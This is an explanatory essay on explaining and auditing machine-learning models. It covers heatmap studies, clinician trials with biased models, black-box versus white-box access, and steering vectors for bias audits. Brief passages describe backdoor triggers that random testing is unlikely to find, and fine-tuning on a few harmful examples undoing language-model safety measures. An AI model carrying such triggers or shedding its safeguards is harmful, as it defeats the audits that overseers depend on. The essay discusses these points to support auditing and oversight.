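The researchers planted spurious signals in X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. The hand models had to estimate which of five stages of development a child's bones had reached. In one version of the training data, every image from the pre-puberty stage had a hospital tag. Other versions had a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead. To check that a model had learned to rely on its signal, the researchers added the signal to images from other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of its answers switched to the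 class associated with the signal. They also trained sound models, for which fewer than 10% of answers switched.

They then compared heatmaps using a standard measure of visual similarity, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with two of the four attribution methods they tested. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals as it works back through the network.

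| Heatmaps compared | Helpful result | Tag, integrated gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, integrated gradients | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: a faulty model's heatmap and an ideal one that highlights only the signal | High | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Unknown signal: faulty and sound models' heatmaps for images without the signal | Low | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
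| False alarm: faulty and sound models' heatmaps for images with the signal | Low | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

An engineer who suspects that a model relies on the tag can choose an image that contains it and will probably see the tag highlighted, but would probably miss a model's reliance on the blur, even after choosing a blurred image. Guided backpropagation highlighted a known tag best, but it also produced similar heatmaps for sound and faulty models.

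False alarms were a problem for every method. For the dog photographs, integrated-gradients heatmaps of faulty models had a similarity of 0.79 to the ideal heatmap, compared with 0.77 for sound models, which ignored the tag. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

The scores for unknown signals are harder to interpret. A score of 0.35 means that the faulty and sound models' heatmaps looked rather different, but the engineer can't use this difference to find a fault because she has only one model. Even if she had a second model to compare it with, a difference might be weak evidence of a fault, since retraining a sound model can also change its heatmaps considerably.

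Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation, both of which require the user to suspect the right problem first. TCAV, a concept method, measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it rarely raised false alarms, but it did poorly on the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the scores did not reveal a problem. The other method ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. It can reveal a tag if the user starts from an image with a tag and notices that the most influential images have one too.

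The researchers also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants saw a dog-breed model's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated whether they would recommend using the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

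| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that when people were warned, only the concept scores led them to reject a faulty model. The first conclusion seems slightly too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores gave faulty models a median rating of 3 and sound ones a 4, while people who saw no explanation gave both a 4. The explanations apparently raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital whose engineers felt neutral about a faulty model might well use it.

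### Information in explanations that people can't see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) challenge the way Adebayo and colleagues measured success. They point out that the similarity scores have different units for different kinds of explanation and are hard to interpret even for one kind. They demonstrate this with made-up heatmaps for simple shapes. On the measure for known signals, a perfect heatmap scored 1.000 and one of random noise scored 0.965.

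Their alternative is to train a second model, a classifier, to look at an explanation and guess whether it came from a faulty model. Its accuracy on models it hasn't seen before is the explanation method's score. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The idea comes from information theory, because the lowest error that any such classifier can achieve depends on how far apart the two sets of explanations are:

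lowest possible loss = 1 − D(explanations from faulty models, explanations from sound models)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two sets have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. The trained classifiers didn't get close enough to the lowest loss for this formula to be useful, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or random noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models to recognise shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each type and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

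| Explanation | First set of shapes: square / stripe / noise | Second set of shapes: square / stripe / noise |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (integrated gradients) | 0.80 / 0.83 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 / 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.87 / 0.70 |
| Concepts | 0.72 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.72 / 0.57 |

All the scores are above 0.5. For the second set of shapes, the classifier was almost always right even when it saw only heatmaps of images that lacked the signal and came from classes unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of a fault in those heatmaps.

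So explanations can contain evidence of a fault that people fail to notice. This doesn't solve the engineer's problem, because the classifier learned from 70 models with the exact fault it was trained to detect, and she has one model and no idea what might be wrong with it. Somebody would have to guess the fault in advance and train many models with it. Cardozo and colleagues also used small artificial images and tested no human participants. Their result is a good reason to develop software that searches explanations for faults, as SpRAy does, but it doesn't contradict Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people struggle to do this by eye.

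### Gender in text

The faults so far have been in images, but *GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of a language model on sentences about people. It takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and creates a male, a female and a non-binary version of each, changing only words such as "she" and "her". The model, BERT, had to identify which version it had received. Since the three versions are otherwise identical, words such as "kitchen" or "car" carry no information about the right answer. If an explanation attributes the model's answer to one of these words, that suggests the model is using a stereotype it learned from the text it was first trained on.

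The benchmark measures the share of the attribution that goes to the changed words:

mass accuracy = Σ sⱼ × hⱼ

Here sⱼ is the share of the total attribution given to word j, and hⱼ is 1 if the word was changed and 0 if it wasn't. A perfect score is 1. The score depends partly on how many words were changed, so it should be compared with a baseline. For example, if two words in a seven-word sentence were changed, spreading the attribution evenly across all seven words would score 0.29.

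In the harder version of the task, where Wilming and colleagues changed only words referring to the subject of the sentence, most of the eight attribution methods scored below 0.25. Scores were often higher when the researchers changed every gendered word. Compared with random attributions, integrated gradients consistently did better than the other methods, and LIME and a version of SHAP also did fairly well.

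The explanations also scored better when adapting BERT to the task included retraining or adjusting its embedding layer, which converts each token into a list of numbers. In the easier task, this step raised accuracy only from 98.7% to 99.8%, so the explanations improved much more than the change in accuracy would suggest. Explanations of a small network trained only on the balanced sentences scored higher still. Wilming and colleagues conclude that BERT's embeddings contain gender bias from its original training and that this bias shows up in the attributions.

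If that is right, attributions can reveal a bias that accuracy figures miss. But when an attribution method highlights "kitchen", the model may be using the word as a sign of gender or for some other purpose, such as cancelling noise. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't tell which from the attributions alone. A developer could investigate further by replacing "kitchen" with "garage" and checking whether the model's answer changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray markers.

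### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Researchers who audit a model can study thousands of heatmaps and run follow-up experiments, but a doctor treating a patient usually sees one explanation at a time. A randomised trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, tested whether explanations protect doctors from a biased model. The trial included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, according to the university's account, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of them received explanations with the model's predictions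 and 231 received only the predictions.

Some of the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models the researchers had biased on purpose. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps of the chest X-ray, and for the biased models they highlighted irrelevant areas, such as bones with low density.

| Help given to the clinician | Change in diagnostic accuracy |
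|---|---|
| Accurate model, prediction only | +2.9 percentage points |
| Accurate model, prediction and heatmap | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 percentage points |
| Biased model, prediction and heatmap | −9.0 percentage points |

Without help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. Biased predictions reduced their accuracy to about 62%, and the heatmaps raised it to only about 64%. Healthcare Dive reports that this 2.3-point gain was not statistically significant.

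To catch the fault, a clinician had to notice that the heatmap highlighted bone, realise that low bone density is a sign of age, and infer that the model was using age in place of evidence of pneumonia. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A plain sentence such as "this model predicts pneumonia for everyone over 80" might have worked better, but someone would have to discover that pattern first, and a heatmap of one patient's X-ray can't show it.

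Finding faults can be hard even when the model is simple. Adebayo and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people had trouble finding mistakes in linear models of house prices, even though they could see the coefficients.

### Better judgement or more trust

Most trials test whether people make better decisions with an explanation than with a prediction alone, and don't include a deliberately biased model. Their results vary. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI and 87.7% with its predictions. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The same review rated only eight of the studies it examined, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias in their methods.

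Two skin cancer studies reached different results with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, AI predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised their trust and confidence but did not significantly improve accuracy further. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. This improvement was significant, although 20 did worse with explanations and 34 did better.

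Even a real gain in accuracy may not mean that people have become better at spotting mistakes. Suppose someone must choose between two options, and an AI system recommends the right one with probability p. The person follows the recommendation with probability a when it is right and b when it is wrong. The person's own accuracy is then

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If an explanation only makes the advice more persuasive, it might raise a and b by the same amount, t. Accuracy then changes by t × (2p − 1). Following the advice 10 percentage points more often raises accuracy by 6 points if the system is right 80% of the time, but lowers it by 2 points if the system is right 40% of the time. In both cases, the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. A trial that uses only an accurate system and reports only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations improved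 people's judgement or just made them trust the system more.

Trials are more informative when they measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) gave people predictions with explanations written by a language model. The explanations made people follow the predictions more often, but reliance on wrong predictions increased at least as much as reliance on right ones. Average accuracy didn't improve, and persuasive explanations made people decide more slowly. The paper also cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that explanations based on features or rules often don't improve decisions more than the prediction alone does.

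*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes one exception, a study in which clinicians did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones when they were given explanations. The Michigan trial also doesn't fit the idea of blind trust very well. Heatmaps didn't help clinicians much when the model was biased, but clinicians who saw them did no worse than those who didn't. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the best kind of support depends on the task, and recommends measuring both how confident people feel and whether they recover from the system's errors.

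The evidence that explanations raise trust is somewhat stronger. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined data from 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between trust and explainability. But explanations did not raise trust in some of the 20 papers on explainability reviewed in *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, and in others they slowed people down or increased their mental effort.

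Trust can also rise without understanding. In *GANterfactual*, people given LIME explanations trusted an AI system about as much as those given counterfactual images, but understood it significantly less well. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians found AI support useful for recognising genetic conditions from faces, although it had little effect on their diagnoses. A hospital could easily be misled if it judged whether explanations worked by asking staff whether they liked them.

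### Explanations of a court ruling

Greater trust may also make people less likely to challenge decisions made about them. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales.

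| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

Explanations made people feel that the process was fairer. Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The effect was considerable but far from complete, as intention to appeal stayed above the scale's midpoint in every group.

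The reported measures cover trust and the wish to appeal, but not whether participants could tell a sound ruling from a faulty one. If explanations discourage appeals against both equally, more mistakes will go uncorrected. Like a refused loan applicant, someone who sees only their own ruling also can't tell how the system treats other people. Courts might still welcome these results, and people have reason to value a respectful explanation of a decision that affects them.

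People may respond differently when they have really lost a case. The Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how AI in the UK justice system had affected the people whose cases it helped to sort, advise on or decide.

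## Is input-output analysis enough to understand a system?

Heatmaps led researchers to suspect that models for detecting COVID-19 relied on the markers in X-rays, but they confirmed this only by swapping the markers and recording the new predictions. If changing the inputs provides the decisive evidence, an auditor might skip explanations and use only input-output analysis. Whether that is enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor of the invented lender could ask what the model does to current applicants, why it does so, or what it would do in another town.

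### Questions that nobody can put to a person

It is very hard to prove that a person has discriminated. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) points out that a manager accused of discrimination may lie, and that even an honest manager may not know whether they discriminated, because people often choose without knowing why and make up reasons afterwards. A manager who has seen an application also can't judge it afresh as if the applicant's sex were different, but a model can be rerun with that detail changed.

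Kleinberg and colleagues add that nobody can find out what an algorithm will do just by reading its code. They call this a mathematical impossibility, because no general procedure can predict from the code alone what every program will do. Some programs are still easy to predict, such as the invented lender's formula. But for a network with millions of weights, the practical way to find out how it treats an applicant is to run it.

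Their proposal needs more than queries, though. They distinguish the "screener", which scores applicants, from the "trainer", which uses past data to build a screener that does best on a chosen objective. Suppose a company's screener recommends fewer women than men. The screener may use sex directly, the company may have chosen an objective that disadvantages women, or the available inputs may describe women's abilities poorly. Disadvantages that women faced before applying could also cause the gap. Queries can reveal whether the screener uses sex directly, but an investigator needs the objective and the training data to distinguish the other causes.

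Kleinberg and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies store every component of an algorithm, including its training data, and open it to examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Sunstein (2020), one of the four authors, repeats this condition in a later co-written article, arguing that algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect "with the right changes to legal and regulatory systems".

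### Testing the finished model

Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. They contrast this with access to the training data, the training procedure or the model's "skeleton" (its structure without the weights), each of which is compatible with many different finished models. Two developers could use the same loan records but make different technical choices, and so produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness. Only tests of the finished model give conclusive evidence about that model. Cen and Alur liken black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting all its parts.

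Input-output tests don't require a company to hand over trade secrets or personal data. Auditors can run them before a system is released and on extreme cases that haven't arisen yet. The same test works on a decision tree and a neural network, so it remains usable if the developer replaces one with the other. To audit human recruiters in the same way, auditors would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and ask them to assess a set of applications, and the recruiters could hide their real preferences.

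Cen and Alur say that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the company uses the same model it submits for testing, under the same conditions. A model's owner can game both tests and explanations, and Cen and Alur list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

Google made a similar argument in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, saying that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as input/output auditing, "than direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues, who quote the statement, call it unsubstantiated. The argument has some force because a machine-learning system's source code mostly contains instructions for training and running the model, while what the model has learned is in its weights. But Google compared queries only with source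 code, not with the weights, training data or documentation. Even if queries are the best way to verify performance, they may not be the best way to find out why a system performs as it does.

### What a system does to its present population

The invented lender's model distinguishes only 2³ = 8 kinds of applicant, so an auditor who has tried all eight can predict every decision without seeing the formula. If the auditor also knows how many applicants of each kind belong to each ethnic group, they can calculate each group's approval rate.

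A model with 40 yes-or-no features has 2⁴⁰ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 35 years, and one more feature would double that. Casper and colleagues give the vast number of possible inputs as their first argument against relying on black-box access.

For questions about the present population, however, the auditor can take a sample. Suppose a failure is any case in which changing only the applicant's sex changes the decision. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen applicants all pass is

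(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Random tests, all passed | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures that this rate would allow among a million applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 3 |

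The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand random tests are as informative about a model with 400 features as about one with 40. The trillion possible inputs are therefore a weak objection to a black-box audit of today's applicants. But the table shows that a model could pass all thousand tests and still fail thousands of times a year at a large lender. The bound also applies only to the population from which the auditor drew the tests.

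Failures may also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose that 1% of applicants are recent immigrants and that the model fails for a quarter of them and for nobody else. The overall failure rate is then 0.25%, and an auditor who tests 1,000 random applicants has an 8% chance of finding no failures. Testing 20 recent immigrants instead would reduce that chance to 0.3%.

Casper and colleagues object that the results of a black-box audit depend on how the auditor chooses the inputs, and this example supports their objection. Records of the training data could partly solve the problem, because an auditor who saw that the data contained hardly any recent immigrants would know where to look. Cen and Alur suggest choosing each new input based on the previous outputs, so that a suspicious result leads to more tests of similar cases.

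### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur recommend treating an audit as a statistical test that starts from a stated presumption. Suppose a rule requires equal approval rates for ethnic groups A and B, and the invented lender's true rates are 40% and 15%. The lender hands over the records of 20 applicants from each group, showing that it approved 8 from A and 3 from B. If the true rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time, so an auditor who presumed that the lender complied would not find a breach. With 200 applicants from each group and approvals of 80 and 30, that probability would be less than one in a million.

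A lender that is presumed to comply therefore has a reason to release as little data as possible. If the auditor instead presumed a breach until the lender showed that the rates differed by no more than a stated margin, 20 records from each group would be too few to show this, and the lender would have a reason to release more.

Cen and Alur find this problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The city's rules require enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify what the auditor should presume. If the auditor presumes that a tool is fair, no amount of data can confirm this with statistical significance, because a significance test can only reject the presumption or fail to reject it.

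### Disparities that need a justification

Even an exact measurement of what a model does may not settle whether it discriminates. Studies of discrimination usually estimate the effect of race on a decision. That effect is zero for the invented lender's model. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) propose measuring "unjustified" disparities instead. Their approach would flag hiring decisions that favour one group over similarly qualified members of another, even if no one intended this or considered group membership.

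Among the invented lender's applicants with steady incomes, the approval rates of groups A and B differ by 50 percentage points. The whole gap is unjustified if these borrowers repay equally often in every postcode, but some of it reflects a difference in risk if borrowers in the favoured postcode repay more often. The model's formula, inputs and outputs are the same in both cases, so the auditor needs repayment records to tell which is true.

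### Why the system does it

Input-output analysis can answer some questions about the reasons for a decision. A refused applicant who wants to know whether their postcode made the difference can get a correct answer from one query that changes only the postcode, and this can be more reliable than an attribution. Other questions are about the computation or the developers' choices, and even perfect knowledge of the outputs may not be enough to answer them.

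A formula and a stored list of scores can give every applicant the same result, as the invented lender's would. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an abstract example with two machines, each with ten internal states, a single button and a display that shows 0 or 1. Whichever state one machine starts in, the other has a starting state that produces the same sequence of displays, however many times someone presses the button. No rule for matching one machine's states to the other's holds from press to press, but an observer who sees only the displays could never tell which machine it was.

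The difference matters if "why" means "by what process", but not to somebody who only wants to know what the display will show. Some philosophers have suggested giving up on understanding the inside of very complex scientific programs and judging them by their record of success. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that on some leading accounts of scientific explanation, explaining a result means identifying the parts that produced it and how they affect one another, which can't be done from inputs and outputs alone.

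Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the general rules by which a system turns inputs into outputs.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened when a particular computer ran the program on particular data.

For the invented lender, functional transparency would mean knowing the scoring rule, structural transparency would mean knowing whether the program multiplies or looks up a stored score, and run transparency would mean knowing whether a clerk entered the applicant's postcode correctly. Creel argues that someone can have any of these without the others. LIME, for example, offers limited functional transparency, because it gives the main factors in one decision but not the steps the model took to reach it.

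Comparing programs' outputs can reveal errors, but fixing them can require knowledge of the code. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project that maps galaxies, ran the same calculation with two standard cosmology programs, CLASS and CAMB. The results differed, which led the scientists to coding errors that other cosmologists had missed when they had only the code to go on. To make the programs agree, the scientists had to check details such as how accurately each one calculated integrals.

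Creel describes another kind of problem that neither outputs nor code would reveal. Some scores used in sentencing use the number of previous arrests to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same crimes, the score will carry that bias into the sentence, even if the program works as its designers intended. To find the bias, an investigator has to know how the police records came about.

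The objective that developers set can be just as important. Cen and Alur recount that, around 2017, part of Facebook's system for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to include misinformation and "toxicity". Queries could have shown that such posts ranked highly, but the weighting explained why. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the objective might have made the company justify or drop it. They also stress that an objective alone doesn't determine how the finished system will behave, so an auditor needs to test the system as well.

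### Tracing a fault to its part

Casper and colleagues also object that black-box access prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. A company might use one filter to block dangerous requests to a language model and another to block dangerous answers from it. An auditor who sees only the final refusal can't tell whether the model would have refused without the filters.

The same applies to a hiring system that Cen and Alur imagine. It sorts applicants into job categories, scores them with a model for that category, then recommends those above a cutoff. Suppose the sorting stage often puts women with engineering experience in the office administrator category. An auditor who could query only the whole system would find that it recommends fewer women for engineering jobs, but could not tell which stage was responsible. If allowed to query each stage separately, the auditor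 could find out without seeing any weights. The objection therefore applies more strongly to testing only the whole system than to input-output analysis in general.

Repairing a fault is harder than finding it. According to Casper and colleagues, the main remedy available after a black-box test is to train the model further on the cases it got wrong. This can require many examples, leave the underlying cause in place or create new faults. They cite studies in which further training on a few harmful examples almost completely undid the safety measures in language models, because those measures had changed how the models usually answered without removing their harmful abilities. Methods that work on a model's internals can sometimes locate a fault more precisely. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests don't necessarily show how to correct a problem.

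### What it will do elsewhere

Suppose the lender whose model fails for a quarter of recent immigrants opens a branch in a town where they make up 40% of applicants. The failure rate rises from 0.25% to 10%, although the model hasn't changed. Passing a thousand tests on the old population would not have ruled this out. The trillion possible inputs become a serious problem here, because inputs too rare to matter in the old population may be common in the new one.

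Models that read text have even more possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. Casper and colleagues say that black-box methods are unreliable for finding faults that ordinary test cases miss. One such fault is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. If the trigger were three particular tokens at the start of a prompt, a prompt of random tokens would have a 1 in 125 trillion chance of setting it off.

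No finite set of tests can rule out every such surprise unless the auditor makes assumptions about the system. Edward Moore proved a version of this in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). He studied machines that have a finite number of internal states, respond to each input with an output, and may change state as they do so. He showed that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in some other one. For example, the second machine could copy the original for as many steps as the experiment lasted and then do something else.

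The eight queries to the invented lender are enough only because its model is, by assumption, a fixed function of three features. If the program also checked the date and raised the pass mark from 70 to 80 every January, eight queries in November wouldn't reveal the change.

An auditor who can restart a machine and knows a limit on its number of internal states could, in principle, establish its behaviour with a finite list of tests. This is because if two machines with at most n states each ever behave differently from their starting states, some sequence of no more than 2n inputs will show the difference. The list may still be impractically long. With two possible inputs at each step and a limit of 20 states, trying every sequence of 40 inputs means about a trillion tests.

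It is important to be able to restart the machine between tests. Calude and colleagues explain that later work on Moore's experiments found it can be impossible to determine which state a machine started in, since every input may change the state. Software auditors can usually avoid this problem by running each test on a fresh copy with the same starting state. Nobody can return a manager to the moment before an interview, which supports Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of software with people.

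Assumptions about a model's form can greatly reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. If a score adds up points for 40 yes-or-no features, the auditor can learn the whole rule from 41 queries, one with every feature off and one with each feature on by itself. If pairs of features can also interact, as income and postcode do for the invented lender, the auditor needs 821. Both figures assume that the auditor sees the score and not just the decision. But those queries can't prove that the assumption about the model's form is right. The model might give extra points for a combination of three features, which none of the 821 queries would include. The auditor can get better evidence from the model's design, such as documentation showing that its structure allows only pairs to interact, so even an audit that relies mainly on queries can benefit from other kinds of access.

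A model can also give correct answers for reasons that will fail later. Creel describes how Google researchers studied a network that recognised objects in photographs. Starting from random noise, they repeatedly altered an image to make the network classify it more strongly as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with parts of the arms lifting them. The researchers suspected that the training data contained no dumbbells without an arm. Creel thinks they probably would not have discovered this from the network's correct answers alone. Relying on arms helps with photographs like those in the training data, but it could cause mistakes in a catalogue of gym equipment.

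### The link between a model and the world

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people pay too much attention to opacity. Sullivan thinks "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to the thing in the world it is meant to help us understand, is what mainly limits our understanding. A network that identifies melanoma from photographs may be opaque, but doctors have extensive independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer. A network said to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces lacks comparable evidence, and a complete description of its calculations wouldn't provide it.

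This argument is a problem for both sides of the dispute over access, because an auditor could know every output of the invented lender's model, and every step of its computation, without knowing whether living in the favoured postcode makes people more likely to repay. If the link between postcode and repayment exists only because a large employer is based there, it could disappear when the employer closes. To predict how well the model will work after that, the lender needs evidence about the local economy.

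Opacity can still make such evidence harder to find, because someone has to find out which features a model uses before deciding which links need evidence. Doctors had good reason to think that COVID-19 changes how the lungs look, but the X-ray models also relied on markers, so this evidence supported only part of what the models were doing. Also, Sullivan's argument is about understanding things in the world, such as disease, while a refused applicant usually wants to understand the decision.

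### How much access to require

The main papers on access largely agree, although their titles suggest otherwise. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum, but not sufficient for every purpose, because it can't show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but argue that closer scrutiny requires more access. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the drawbacks of fuller access. Cen and Alur think that full access to the development process is often unnecessary, since large-scale audits can't be tailored to every system. They also think it could expose a company's most valuable secrets.

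Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can study a model's internals without taking a copy. The developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses remotely. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, then submit them to run on the real ones. For unrestricted access, they could work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors already see confidential records under rules on secrecy and conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that remote access is hard to design because some results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

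The lobbying dispute in which Google made its statement has continued. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, through queries or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". In June 2025 the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) proposed removing the Act's provisions on access to source code. Draft rules open for comment in April 2026 instead specified that the Commission's access could include model weights and hosting infrastructure.

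The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, supported these powers as a basis for rigorous, independent evaluations. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, called the proposed access unlimited and "clearly disproportionate". BSA, a software industry group, objected to a clause that would give the Commission every level of access the provider's employees have. It complained that nothing in the draft limited this access to what an evaluation needed, even though the Act requires each request to state its purpose.

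BSA's complaint about purpose is reasonable, but it doesn't support limiting evaluators to queries. Queries alone may be enough to measure how often a model treats men and women differently on a defined set of cases, but finding out why it does so may require the training data or the developer's records. Evaluators of a general-purpose model also have to consider uses that nobody has listed, and a sample of inputs and outputs provides the least assurance about those uses.

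## What does looking inside a model add to the search for bias?

A paired test for gender bias in a language model usually changes a word in the prompt, such as "female" to "male". But an applicant's name, job and interests also carry information about gender, and nobody can list and alter every cue. An auditor with white-box access can instead change the model's internal representation of gender and leave the text as it is.

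### Finding a concept direction and steering along it

A language model's activations include a list of numbers for each token of the prompt, which every layer updates. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, but the difference between whole lists can. If we average the activations at one layer for many texts about women and subtract the average for texts about men, we get a rough record of how the model represents gender at that layer. Researchers call this difference a concept direction because it points from the male average to the female one.

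Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for women and (1, 1) for men. The arrow between them then points along the first number. For an applicant whose activation is (2.6, 4), an auditor could set the first number to 2, halfway between the two averages, then raise it to 3 or lower it to 1 and run the remaining layers. The second number, which might represent income, stays at 4. Changing activations this way is called steering.

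Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, turn steering into a test for bias. They refine the simple difference of averages by giving more weight to texts that the model itself associates strongly with one gender. They then replace each activation h with

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv, where ρ = (h − h₀) · v̂

Here v̂ is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and h₀ is the average activation for texts with no clear gender. The number ρ measures how far the activation already leans towards one gender, so subtracting ρv̂ makes it neutral. The auditor then chooses λ, from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). The vector v points in the same direction as v̂, but is scaled so that this range of λ matches the spread of gender signals in a set of example texts.

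Cyberey and colleagues run every test case at eleven values of λ, fit a straight line to the outputs, and use its slope as the bias score. A slope of 5 means that moving from neutral to the feminine end raises the output by 5 points, so the masculine and feminine ends differ by 10. A paired test compares the male and female versions directly, so its scores aren't in quite the same units.

### Four simulated decisions

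Cyberey and colleagues compared steering with paired tests on small models whose weights anyone can download. Some were general-purpose, and others had extra training in law, finance or medicine.

| Task | What the model read | What the paired test changed | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 1,000 profiles of German bank customers | Stated gender | Probability of a "bad" rating |
| Admissions | Grades, activities, recommendation letters and first name | First name | Probability of admission |
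| Medicine | Exam questions about a patient | Stated gender or ethnicity | Accuracy |
| Court | A sentence spoken by the defendant, as the only evidence | Dialect (African American or white mainstream English) | Rates of conviction and of death sentences |

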